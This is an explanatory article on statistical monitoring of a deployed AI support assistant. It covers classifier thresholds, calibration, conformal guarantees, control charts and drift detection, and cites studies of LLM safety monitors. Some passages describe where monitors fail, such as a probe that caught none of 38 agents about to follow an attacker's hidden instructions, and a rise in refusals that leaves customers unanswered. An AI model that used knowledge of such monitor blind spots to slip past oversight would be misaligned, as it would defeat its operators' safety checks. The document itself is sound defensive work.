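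Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses a similar sum to compare classifiers of harmful content:

cost = (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate,

where λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false flag. With the support company's figures (a prevalence of 0.1% and a λ of 250), never flagging anything would cost 0.25. The six general language models that Hu tested would cost between 0.21 and 0.87 with the error rates he measured. So at best they would barely beat doing nothing, and the worst would cost more than three times as much. Hu's test items include some designed to provoke false flags, and the models should do better on ordinary support traffic. But the models simply picked "flag" or "do not flag", whichever they found more likely, and there is no reason why that cut-off should suit a company for which misses are rare and expensive.

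### When a score is a probability

The 0.4% rule works only with a calibrated score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the problem occurs, so that 30% of the replies that score 30% are harmful. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee this. Halving every score would keep the replies in the same order and leave the AUROC unchanged, but the scores would no longer be calibrated.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Software sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

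expected calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in the bin and N is the total. For Hu's six general models, this error ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, and all six were overconfident.

Temperature scaling is a simple remedy. It divides the logarithm of the odds by one number, which the developer fits on labelled examples. The best value in Hu's tests ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 7B to 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. If Llama puts the probability of harm at 99.9%, the odds are 999 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 6.9. Dividing by 9 gives 0.77, which corresponds to a probability of 68%. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of the six models by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. It didn't change the order of the items or which ones scored above 50%, so it can't help a classifier that ranks dangerous replies too low.

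*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that specialised safety classifiers were miscalibrated too. It warned that temperature scaling needs labelled examples, which operators may not have for real traffic.

Even a score that is well calibrated on a test set needs adjusting if harmful items are much more common in the test than in use. Half of Hu's items were harmful. Suppose the support classifier is calibrated on a set like that and gives a reply a score of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is harmful. In real traffic there are 999 acceptable replies for each harmful one, so the odds become 4 to 999, a probability of 0.4%. The company's cost threshold of 0.4% therefore corresponds to a classifier score of 80%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, describes this kind of adjustment. The company can make it without retraining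 the classifier, and can also move the threshold if the costs change. If a missed reply cost $1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.2%.

A low average calibration error isn't enough for a problem this rare. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3% for one safety classifier, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. The lower figure is good by the usual standards, but it is nearly four times the support company's threshold. Even a program with no calibration error, such as one that gave every support reply a score of 0.1%, could be useless for deciding which replies to flag.

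The company should therefore check the score's accuracy near the threshold it plans to use. If staff read 10,000 replies with scores near 0.4%, they should find about 40 harmful ones, which would show that the true share is between roughly 0.28% and 0.52%. The score's accuracy at 30% or 70% doesn't matter for this decision. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a score only needs to be calibrated at the threshold, as long as nobody wants to move it later.

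### Choosing by review capacity

If staff can review only 500 replies a day, they can't read all 1,899 flagged replies. The obvious solution is to read the 500 with the highest scores. This requires the classifier to rank replies well, but its scores don't need to be calibrated. A random 500 of the flagged replies would include about 237 harmful ones. The top 500 could include any number up to 500, depending on how well the classifier ranks the replies it flags.

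The company should calculate what this choice costs. Even if all 500 reviewed replies were harmful, the 1,399 unread flags would contain another 400. Missing those would cost $200,000 a day, while reading all the unread flags would cost $2,798. The company should therefore hire more reviewers, unless it doubts that a missed harmful reply costs $500.

Since replies arrive all day, the software can't wait until midnight to find the top 500. It could use the 500th-highest score from a typical recent day as its threshold. The queue would then grow on a day with more harmful replies than usual, and someone would notice. If the software instead adjusted the threshold to produce 500 flags every day, the chart of daily flags would stay flat even if the replies got worse. A company that adjusts the threshold this way should also count how many replies pass a fixed one.

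The company can't start with the highest-scoring replies if too many have the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested a classifier that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. If all 1,899 flagged replies scored 1, the company couldn't use the scores to pick the worst 500. The classifier also kept only about a tenth of its recall when the allowed false positive rate was 1%.

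### Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms

The company may care most about how often it disturbs customers who got a perfectly good answer, especially if a flag holds up the reply. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the false positive rate below a set limit. It doesn't need calibrated scores and makes no assumption about how they are distributed. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to language models. For the support assistant, it would work like this:

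1. The company chooses a limit, such as 5% of acceptable replies.
2. People label a random sample of recent replies that the classifier has not seen in training, and the company keeps the acceptable ones as its calibration set. Suppose there are 199.
3. The classifier scores all 199.
4. For each possible threshold, the software counts the calibration replies that would get a flag. It adds one to this count, then divides by the size of the set plus one.
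5. It picks the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than 5%.

With 199 replies, at most nine may get a flag, because (9 + 1) ÷ (199 + 1) is exactly 5%.

The extra one stands for the next reply, whose score is not yet known. If a new acceptable reply comes from the same source as the 199 calibration replies, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score, so the software flags the new reply only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 10 in 200 chance of happening.

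A limit of 0.1%, like the invented classifier's rate, requires at least 999 acceptable replies. With fewer, the extra one alone would exceed the limit, so the method would flag nothing.

This guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. A set that happens to contain unusually few suspicious replies leads to a threshold that is too low. With 199 replies and nine flags, there is a 46% chance that the true false positive rate is above 5%, and it could easily be between 2.4% and 8.4%.

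The stricter version guarantees, with a chosen confidence (usually 95%), that the true rate is within the limit. For each threshold, the software uses the number of flags in the calibration set to calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. It then picks the lowest threshold for which this upper bound is within the limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses an exact bound, and the last column of this table follows its method. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious bound.

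| Acceptable replies in the calibration set | Limit | Flags allowed, guarantee on average | Flags allowed, guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 5% | 9 | 4 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 96,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 79 |

If the true rate of false flags is 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 2,995 replies is just below 5% (0.999 to the power of 2,995). For a 5% limit on the false-flag rate, the same calculation gives 59 replies.

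A calibration set of the minimum size also causes the company to miss harmful replies that a lower threshold would catch. With 2,995 replies, the threshold has to be at least as high as the score of the most suspicious acceptable reply in the set. The true false positive rate will then average about 0.03%, only a third of what the company was willing to accept. With 96,000 replies, it could get much closer to the limit.

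### What the guarantee leaves open

A classifier can stay within a limit on false alarms and still miss many problems. Gao tested several detectors that use a model's internal activity. A detector for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but found only 64% of them at a threshold set for a 5% limit on false alarms. Another, for AI agents about to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, had an AUROC of 0.92 but found none of the 38 cases at a threshold set for the same limit.

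The company can instead put the limit on misses, using harmful replies as the calibration set. With 199 such replies and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most 19. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, this kept misses within the limit, but false alarms were high when the limit was low. The company can guarantee only one of the two rates and has to accept whatever the other turns out to be. Calibration would also be a problem, because the harmful replies in the company's gold set aren't a random sample.

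Both versions of the guarantee assume that the calibration replies resemble live ones. In Gao's test of agents under attack, two thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Gao calculates that if the calibration tasks and the new tasks had come from the same source, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%. The mathematics was sound, but the new tasks differed from the calibration tasks. The support company could also exceed its intended false alarm rate after launching a product whose manual is full of warnings.

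Labelling mistakes can also ruin a small calibration set. A random sample of 2,995 replies should contain about three harmful ones. If a reviewer marks one of them as acceptable, that reply may well have the highest score in the set, and the company would then choose a threshold too high to flag similar replies. A second person should check the few replies with the highest scores.

### A single threshold against sequential tests

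Schirmer and colleagues tested these methods while a language model was still writing. After each step, a second model scores how safe or correct the output looks so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this score drops below the threshold. They compared this with two versions of a sequential hypothesis test, which estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are for a bad output than for a good one and raises an alarm when this ratio gets high enough. The test needs a separate trained estimator for each step, whereas the simpler method needs only the threshold.

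The tests used three sets of data:

| Data | What counts as a problem | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, worked solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B | A wrong final answer | A model trained to judge each step of a solution |
| Anthropic Red Teaming, conversations in which people try to provoke harmful answers | A successful attack | Llama Guard, after each turn |
| FineHarm, single exchanges | A harmful answer | A small model trained on FineHarm to judge each token |

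False alarms stayed within the limit for every method except one version of the sequential test, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. A sequential test had the highest recall on the red teaming conversations, but the single thresholds had the highest recall on FineHarm.

The single thresholds raised alarms earlier than the sequential tests in all three sets. On the maths problems, the single thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps, while the sequential tests found more of the wrong solutions but took much longer. Earlier alarms would help a support company that wants to stop a reply before the customer reads it. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because each method's delay is averaged over only the problems it caught, and some of the extra problems that the sequential tests caught may have become visible late.

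The source of the score made more difference than the choice of method. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for exactly that task, but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard on the red teaming conversations. Schirmer and colleagues also tried scoring Mistral's maths solutions without a second model, using the probability Mistral had assigned to the least probable token in each step. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, recall was around 50%, compared with over 90% for the separate model.

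The comparison with token probabilities covered limits from 5% to 50%, which are far looser than the support company could accept. At 5%, the company could get 49,950 false flags a day. The study is good evidence that a simple threshold can compete with a complicated test, but it doesn't show that either would be useful at 0.1%.

### Moving the cut-off on a five-point score

Many LLM judges give whole numbers instead of probabilities, which leaves only a few possible thresholds. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies a driving model from NVIDIA that writes down an intention and then plans a path for the car. A judge scores how well the path matches the stated intention, from 1 (contradicts it) to 5 (clearly agrees with it). The study used 100 pairs of intention and path, 26 of which people had labelled as inconsistent.

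These results are for Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, when it could see the car's position in its lane. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Flag if the score is at most | Precision | Recall | False flags among 74 consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 81% | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 96% | 17 |
| 4 | 34% | 100% | about 50 |

Yu and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 1 when the response is disruptive, such as switching to an emergency manoeuvre, and a cut-off of 4 only when it causes little disruption, such as saving the plan for later review. They used 2 in their main tests, and it gave the best balance of precision and recall for all four judges. They compared the cut-offs on the same pairs they used for the evaluation, so the table shows how sensitive the results are to the cut-off but can't replace choosing one on separate data.

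More than a quarter of these pairs were inconsistent. If only 0.1% were, the same judge with a cut-off of 2 would have a precision of about 1.5%. The operator could not fix this by adjusting the threshold slightly, because the next stricter setting would lose two-thirds of the recall. For a rare problem, an operator would do better with a judge that gives a finer score, provided the extra detail is informative.

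### False alarms per step and per session

The thing that a classifier scores is often smaller than the thing that a person has to review. Suppose the support company replaces its chatbot with an agent that takes 50 steps to handle a return, and a classifier checks every step. If it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a perfectly good session is

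1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

A classifier that seems to wrongly flag 1% of steps would interrupt about 40% of sessions. To keep false alarms to 1% of sessions, the company would need to lower the rate to 0.02% of steps.

The errors are probably not independent. An unusual product name, for example, might cause a false flag at every step that mentions it, which would concentrate the flags in a few sessions. Gao points out that if we don't know how the errors are related, we know only that the false flag rate per session lies between the rate per step and that rate times the number of steps. Here, that range is 1% to 50%.

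The same effect can occur within a single long text. Some of Kramár and colleagues' probes score every token and use the highest scores, so a longer prompt is more likely to produce a high score by chance. One such probe wrongly flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of ordinary prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The version the team selected for further tests first averages the scores over windows of ten tokens. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones.

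The company can avoid guessing how errors are related by calibrating on whole sessions. It uses the highest score in each acceptable session as that session's score, then chooses the threshold as before. Schirmer and colleagues do the same for whole outputs, counting an output as flagged if any step crosses the threshold.

The disadvantage is that each session then counts as only one calibration example. A 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent acceptable sessions, however many steps they contain. Gao's calibration data for an agent that used a web browser included only 23 independent groups of acceptable tasks, and even a 10% limit needs 29. His rule therefore set no threshold, and the detector raised no alarms. He warns against reporting that as a false alarm rate of zero.

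Another option is to require two flags in a row. Yu and colleagues tried this with a small judge, Qwen3.5 4B, on 92 of their pairs. Precision rose from 58% to 88%, but recall fell from 88% to 60%. This rule suits problems that last several steps, but a refund agent may send the money in a single step, and the money would be gone before a second flag.

### One threshold for review and another for blocking

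The flags described so far send a reply to a reviewer. If the company can also block replies automatically, it needs a second, higher threshold, because blocking a good reply usually costs more than reviewing it. Suppose each wrongly blocked reply costs $10 in annoyed customers and repeated questions. If a reply has a probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × 10 dollars on average, compared with $2 for a review. Blocking is cheaper when *p* is above 1 − 2 ÷ 10, or 80%. The company would then deliver replies whose probability of harm is below 0.4% without a review, have people review those between 0.4% and 80%, and block the rest.

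*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* gives this rule in general form and applies it to predicting heart failure. Software clears patients with a risk below 5%, doctors review those between 5% and 80%, and software classifies those above 80% as positive. These thresholds imply that missing a patient is 20 times as bad as a review, and a false positive is five times as bad as a review.

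Two thresholds make sense only if reviews are cheap compared with both kinds of error. As reviews get more expensive, the band between the thresholds shrinks. At about $9.80 per review, the support company's two thresholds would meet at 2%, and the company should block everything above that.

They also make most sense when the software is more reliable at the extremes than in the middle, and whether this is true depends on the model. For each model, Hu sent the half of the items it was least confident about to human review. The error rate on the remaining half was 4.4% for Qwen2.5 32B, down from 13.6% on all items. For OLMo 2 7B it was still 24.7%, so a company that let OLMo act alone when it was confident would make a lot of mistakes.

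A second model can check the middle band before people do. Kramár and colleagues used a probe that takes little compute to classify the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of requests passed on, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. The support company could have an LLM judge read its middle band and leave only the judge's doubtful cases to staff.

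The lower threshold can depend on when the review happens. A customer won't wait two hours for a reviewer, so the company would probably deliver the replies in the middle band and review them afterwards. If a phone call the same day prevents only half of the harm, a review is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 0.8%. The 8,101 replies of which 0.62% are harmful would then, on average, no longer be worth reviewing.

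Automatic blocking also requires a much more precise score than review does. On a scale calibrated with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable replies, a reply in the company's traffic has an 80% probability of being harmful at a score of about 99.97%, whereas the review threshold is a score of 80%. Many classifiers can't reliably distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%. The company can test its classifier by having people read a few hundred replies that score above the proposed blocking threshold. If clearly fewer than 80% of them are harmful, it should raise that threshold or leave the decision to its reviewers.

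## Detecting a change in a metric over time

The support assistant produces about 1,899 flags a day even when nothing is wrong, so single flags can't show whether it is getting worse. To detect that, the company also needs a threshold on the daily number of flags. Ordinary variation will cause false alarms if this threshold is close to the usual number, but if it is far from it, a real change can go on for weeks before anyone gets an alert.

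### The baseline and ordinary variation

The company first needs a baseline, which is the metric's average and day-to-day variation over a period when the assistant worked normally. In the invented example, the average is 1,899 flags a day with a standard deviation of 90, so about two days in three have between 1,809 and 1,989 flags.

If every reply had the same small chance of a flag, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be only √(1,000,000 × 0.0019 × 0.9981), or about 44. The rest of the variation comes from differences between days, such as which products customers ask about. The company should therefore measure the standard deviation from past days instead of calculating it from the amount of traffic. If it used 44, an alert limit of three standard deviations would produce a false alarm about once a week.

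Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, doubtful labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics cause more of the variation in Pinterest's daily prevalence estimates than sampling error does. Labelling more posts doesn't help in those areas, so the team works on its prompts and has people check more of the labels.

The number of flags also varies with traffic. On a Sunday with 800,000 replies, the assistant would produce about 1,519 flags, more than four standard deviations below the average, even if its behaviour had not changed. The company should chart flags per million replies and, if weekends still look different, compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks.

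A short baseline is better than a longer one that contains an old incident. Suppose the company used a 60-day baseline, and for one week of it the share of harmful replies had doubled to 0.2%. The average would be about 2,000 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 300. A limit three standard deviations above the average would be about 2,900, so a second incident of the same size, at about 2,800 flags a day, would probably not trigger an alert on its first day.

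### The three-sigma chart

The simplest method is the three-sigma control chart, also called a Shewhart chart, which factories have long used to monitor quality. (Sigma is the usual symbol for the standard deviation.) The software calculates two limits from the baseline and raises an alert on any day outside them:

upper limit = 1,899 + 3 × 90 = 2,169

lower limit = 1,899 − 3 × 90 = 1,629

If the daily numbers follow a normal distribution, a day falls outside these limits by chance with a probability of 0.0027, so the company gets a false alarm about once in 370 days. *What are Control Charts?*, in NIST's statistical handbook, calls a risk of about this size customary but arbitrary. A company that can tolerate more false alarms can use narrower limits.

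Suppose a new version of the assistant raises the prevalence of harmful replies from 0.10% to 0.12%. The classifier catches 180 of the 200 additional harmful replies, so the average rises to about 2,079 flags. This is two standard deviations above the old average but one below the upper limit. Each day has a 16% chance of crossing the limit, so the alert takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.16, or about six days. The chance of no alert is 50% over the first four days and 9% over the first two weeks.

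The three-sigma rule gives more false alarms when counts are very low, because their distribution is lopsided. In NIST's example, an event occurs 0.8 times a day on average and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. The upper limit is 3.48, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.9% instead of the intended 0.1%. If the company had a label for replies that led to a reported injury, averaging 0.8 a day, that chart would give three or four false alarms a year.

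Limits also miss patterns that are obvious to someone looking at the chart. NIST gives an example in which all 30 points are inside the limits, but the first 25 are above the average and the last five are below it, so something has probably changed.

### The cumulative sum chart

The three-sigma chart considers each day separately, so four fairly high days in a row count for no more than one. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. For increases, the software calculates

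S today = max(0, S yesterday + (today's flags − 1,899) ÷ 90 − k),

and raises an alert when S exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* is a small amount that it subtracts every day so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The sum can't go below zero, because otherwise a long run of good days would hide a later increase. This is a version of the tabular method in NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, with the flags measured in standard deviations. The handbook gives a rule of thumb in which *k* is half the shift that the operator wants to detect and *h* is 4 or 5.

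Here is an invented week with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. The prevalence rises to 0.12% at the start of day 3.

| Day | Flags | Standard deviations above the average | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,872 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,935 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,052 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2,133 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2,007 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,124 | 2.5 | 6.0 (alert) |

None of these days reaches the three-sigma limit of 2,169. On the chart, S was last at zero on day 2, which suggests the trouble started around then, so staff should look at what the company released at about that time.

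NIST lists how long both charts take on average for shifts of different sizes. Converted to the support assistant, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the figures are:

| New prevalence | Extra flags a day | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 90 | 44 days | 10.4 days |
| 0.12% | 180 | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
| 0.13% | 270 | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |
| 0.14% | 360 | 1.2 days | 2.0 days |

For the rise to 0.12%, the CUSUM saves a little over two days, during which the assistant would give about 460 additional harmful replies. For a rise to 0.11%, it saves a month. (A note below NIST's table says to add 0.5 to the listed shifts, but this contradicts the table. The handbook separately calculates 44 days for a shift of one standard deviation on the three-sigma chart, which matches the table as printed.)

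The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms. NIST's figures are one in 930 days for the CUSUM and one in 371 days for the three-sigma chart, but these overstate the difference because this CUSUM detects only increases, while the three-sigma chart has limits on both sides. With only the upper limit, the three-sigma chart would give one false alarm in about 740 days. A CUSUM that detects changes in both directions gives one in 465 days, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

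A three-sigma chart detects big jumps faster than a CUSUM. In NIST's worked example of a CUSUM, a measurement whose average should be 325 jumps to about 328 at the 13th sample, and the CUSUM raises an alert at the 14th. The 13th sample is already more than five standard deviations too high, so a three-sigma chart would have raised an alert one sample earlier. The company can run both charts on its most important metric and accept slightly more false alarms.

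The company can also choose *k* for the change it cares about most. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best *k* among charts with the same false alarm rate is half the target shift. A *k* of 0.5 is therefore best for detecting a rise to 0.11%. If the company mainly worried about rises to 0.12%, it should use a *k* of 1 with a lower *h*, but it would then detect smaller rises later.

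A third chart, the exponentially weighted moving average, plots a running average in which older days count less and less. NIST suggests giving the newest day a weight of 20% to 30%. At a weight of 30%, the standard deviation of the running average is 42% of the daily one, so the company's upper limit would be 1,899 + 3 × 0.42 × 90, or about 2,012 flags. Like the CUSUM, this chart is good at detecting small or gradual changes. It may be easier to explain to managers, because its points are still numbers of flags.

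### What to chart, and how many charts

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that operators should monitor more than the number of flags for harmful advice. They should also monitor refusals, the calibration of scores, error rates for particular groups of users, agreement with retrieved documents, and how often people correct the system. Operators can track any of these as a daily number with a baseline and limits. The article is conceptual and contains no experiments, but it isn't hard to find cases where charting an extra metric would help.

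Suppose an update raises the support assistant's refusal rate from 2% to 5%, so that 30,000 more customers a day get no answer. Refusals contain no advice, so harmful replies fall by about 3% and the daily number of flags falls by about 58, which is less than one standard deviation. A chart of refusals would show the change on the first day, but the chart of flags would look normal or slightly better.

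Separate charts for groups of customers can help just as much. If 5% of traffic is in German, and the prevalence of harmful advice in German triples to 0.3%, the classifier adds 90 flags a day. On the overall chart this is an increase of one standard deviation, which takes 44 days to detect with three-sigma limits. But German replies normally produce only about 95 flags a day, so on their own chart the daily count nearly doubles.

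Tracking ten labels in five languages requires 50 charts. With three-sigma limits, 50 independent charts produce 50 × 0.0027 = 0.135 false alarms a day, or about one a week. Someone has to investigate each one, and after a few months of false alarms they will probably investigate less carefully.

Widening the limits to four standard deviations would reduce the false alarms from 50 charts to about one a year, but it would increase the average delay in detecting the rise to 0.12% from six days to 44. A better compromise is to keep three-sigma limits or a CUSUM for a handful of important metrics and use four-sigma limits, which would detect only large changes, for the rest.

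In practice the charts won't be independent. If 20 of them use the same classifier, a bad update to it can trigger most of them on the same morning. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they arrive in bunches. A bunch of alerts from unrelated topics is therefore a reason to check the classifier first.

### A rise in harm or a change in the classifier

Suppose the classifier's false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12% while the share of harmful replies stays the same. The daily total then rises by 200, to about 2,099 flags. On any of the charts above, this looks like the rise in prevalence, which added 180 flags.

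Drift is a change over time that alters what a metric means. Xie lists its possible sources as changes in users, prompts, retrieved documents, tools, the model and the rules on refusals. Changes in the classifier, such as a new model or prompt, belong on the list too.

People can tell the two cases apart by reading a random sample of the flagged replies. If harmful advice has become more common, a larger share of the flags will be correct. If the classifier has become too suspicious, a smaller share will be. To find out whether the classifier itself has changed, the company can also run it again on stored replies from before the rise. These are the average results for the support assistant:

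| What changed | Flags a day | Harmful among 500 reviewed flags | Old replies, labelled again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,899 | 237 | Same number of flags |
| More harmful advice | 2,079 | 260 | Same number of flags |
| A more suspicious classifier | 2,099 | 214 | More flags |
| More acceptable replies that look harmful | 2,099 | 214 | Same number of flags |

The difference between 260 and 214 is about four times the standard deviation of such a count, so 500 reviews are usually enough to decide between them. Showing that either differs from the normal 237 is harder, because that gap is only two standard deviations. The company could review all of the day's flags if the result is close.

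The last row might follow the launch of a product whose manual is full of warnings. According to Xie, a detected change can also mean that old calibration guarantees no longer hold, and the company would then have to choose its flagging threshold again.

A sample of flagged replies can't show that recall has fallen. If prevalence rose to 0.12% while recall fell from 90% to 75%, the classifier would still catch 900 harmful replies a day, and both the number of flags and their precision would stay the same. People also have to read unflagged replies to detect the fall in recall.

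Labelling errors tend to inflate the measured rate of a rare problem, so Pinterest checks sudden rises before accepting them as real. When an alert fires, the team labels the same sampled posts again, and policy specialists then check the posts that contributed most to the rise. If the labeller was at fault, the team re-estimates the labeller's error rates, applies the Rogan-Gladen correction and recalculates the metric for the affected days.

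If the same popular post keeps appearing as a violation, specialists decide whether the policy is unclear, the post is a new kind of threat, or the label is wrong. The support company should also look for repeated replies, because a hundred extra flags for the same sentence about fuses may need only one decision.

### Why daily testing breaks ordinary significance levels

The company could review some flags every day instead of waiting for an alert, and test each day's sample for a fall in precision. At the usual 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if precision hasn't changed. Over two weeks of daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%.

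Combining all the data collected so far reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the company tests the growing total every day, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five days and 25% after twenty. If the tests continue forever, a false alarm is certain. The company stops and raises an alert as soon as a result looks significant, so each day's test is another opportunity for a false alarm. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and Xie mentions it as a reason to use tests that remain valid whenever the operator stops.

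One such test works like a series of fair bets. The company starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each reviewed flag that precision has fallen from its normal 47.4% to 42.9%, the value it would have with the more suspicious classifier. After each review, the software multiplies the money by the probability of the result at the lower precision, divided by its probability at the normal one:

- If the flagged reply was acceptable, it multiplies by 57.1 ÷ 52.6, or about 1.09.
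- If the flagged reply was harmful, it multiplies by 42.9 ÷ 47.4, or about 0.90.

As long as precision is normal, these bets break even on average. A player who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The company can therefore check the total after every review and raise an alert when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If precision has fallen to 42.9%, the total should reach $20 after roughly 750 reviews, which is during the second day at 500 reviews a day.

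A three-sigma control chart will eventually give a false alarm, and the company only knows how often to expect one. A test that is valid at any time limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. It needs stronger evidence, so it usually takes longer to detect a given change than a chart with a typical limit. A control chart is probably good enough if an alert only makes somebody look at a few hundred replies, but the stricter test is more attractive if an alert leads to something expensive, such as taking the assistant offline.

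### The smallest change a weekly average can show

Pinterest smooths its estimates with a seven-day average and raises alerts on weekly shifts. To decide how many posts to label, the team calculates the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that a comparison of two weeks would detect with a chosen probability. The calculation has three steps:

1. If the daily errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, an average of seven days has a variance of σ² ÷ 7.
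2. The difference between two separate weekly averages has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is σ × √(2 ÷ 7), or 0.53σ.
3. A test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of 1.96 of these standard deviations. For an 80% chance of reaching that, the true difference has to be 0.84 of them larger, or 2.80 altogether.

The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.80 × 0.53σ, or about 1.5σ. Pinterest's dashboards show each day's margin of error, which is 1.96σ, so the team can also get the minimum detectable effect by multiplying that margin by 0.76.

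For the support assistant, 1.5 × 90 is about 135 extra flags a day, or 7% of the usual number. Because false flags hardly increase, this corresponds to a 15% rise in prevalence, from 0.10% to 0.115%. A company that promised to detect a 7% increase in harmful advice would therefore overstate the sensitivity of its monitoring by a factor of two.

Dobi and colleagues give typical figures for three policy areas:

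| Policy area | Posts labelled a day | Minimum detectable effect, relative to the area's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Area C has the best sensitivity despite having the fewest labels. The areas differ in how common violations are and how good the risk scores are, so a number of labels that is enough for one area may be far too small for another. Within one area, halving the detectable change takes about four times as many labels if sampling error is the main source of variation.

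Pinterest's software notifies the person on duty when a weekly shift exceeds the minimum detectable effect for that policy. If this is literally the alert limit, a true change of exactly that size would trigger the alert only about half of the time, not 80%, because random error is as likely to lower the observed change as to raise it. The 80% chance of detection applies to a lower alert limit of 1.96 standard deviations. For the support assistant, an alert limit of 135 flags would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 175. It would also reduce the chance of a false alarm in one comparison from 5% to 0.5%, which may well be worth the lost sensitivity.

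The calculation assumes that errors on different days are independent, but they may be correlated, for example when a wave of questions about a new phone lasts a week. If the correlation between one day and the next were 0.5 and halved with every further day, the minimum detectable effect for the support assistant would rise from 135 to roughly 200 flags, and the weekly comparison could no longer reliably detect the increase to 0.12%. Such correlation would also cause more false alarms on the control charts. Dobi and colleagues treat their formula as a best case and check it against past variation.

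Waiting for a weekly comparison can still be worthwhile. After the rise to 0.12%, comparing the first full week with the previous week has a 96% chance of producing an alert, if the days are independent and the limit is 1.96 standard deviations. A three-sigma chart has a 70% chance of producing one by the end of that week. But part of the weekly test's advantage comes from its looser limit, which gives it a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, compared with about 2% for the three-sigma chart.

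### Combining few human labels with many automatic ones

The flags themselves can mislead, and human labels are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two in a test that is valid at any time. At each time step, their software receives a small number of outputs with human labels and a larger number without. In the main experiments there was one labelled output per step and 15 unlabelled ones. The method then works as follows:

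1. A second model labels all 16 outputs, and the software calculates the error rate among the 15 from these automatic labels.
2. The software uses the output with both kinds of label to correct the automatic error rate. This is the same kind of correction as in PPI++, and it remains right on average even if the second model is bad at labelling.
3. It averages the corrected error rates since monitoring began and calculates a lower bound for the true average. With a chosen probability, this bound holds at every time step, so the operator can check it as often as it likes.
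4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the highest plausible error rate from before deployment by more than a tolerance that the operator has set.

The software also adjusts the weight of the automatic labels based on how well they matched the human labels over the previous 60 steps. It excludes the current step because including it could bias the estimate.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, while it answered questions from several standard test sets. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model had also failed to answer. The model's true average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The new method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a similar method that used only the human labels. This shortened the delay after the crossing from 250 steps to about 220, a 12% reduction.

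A better labelling model made more difference. The average alarm came at step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. In a test on images that gradually became noisier, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised its alarm at about step 760, and the method with only human labels at about step 800. An earlier method that used no human labels during deployment gave no alarm in the time available.

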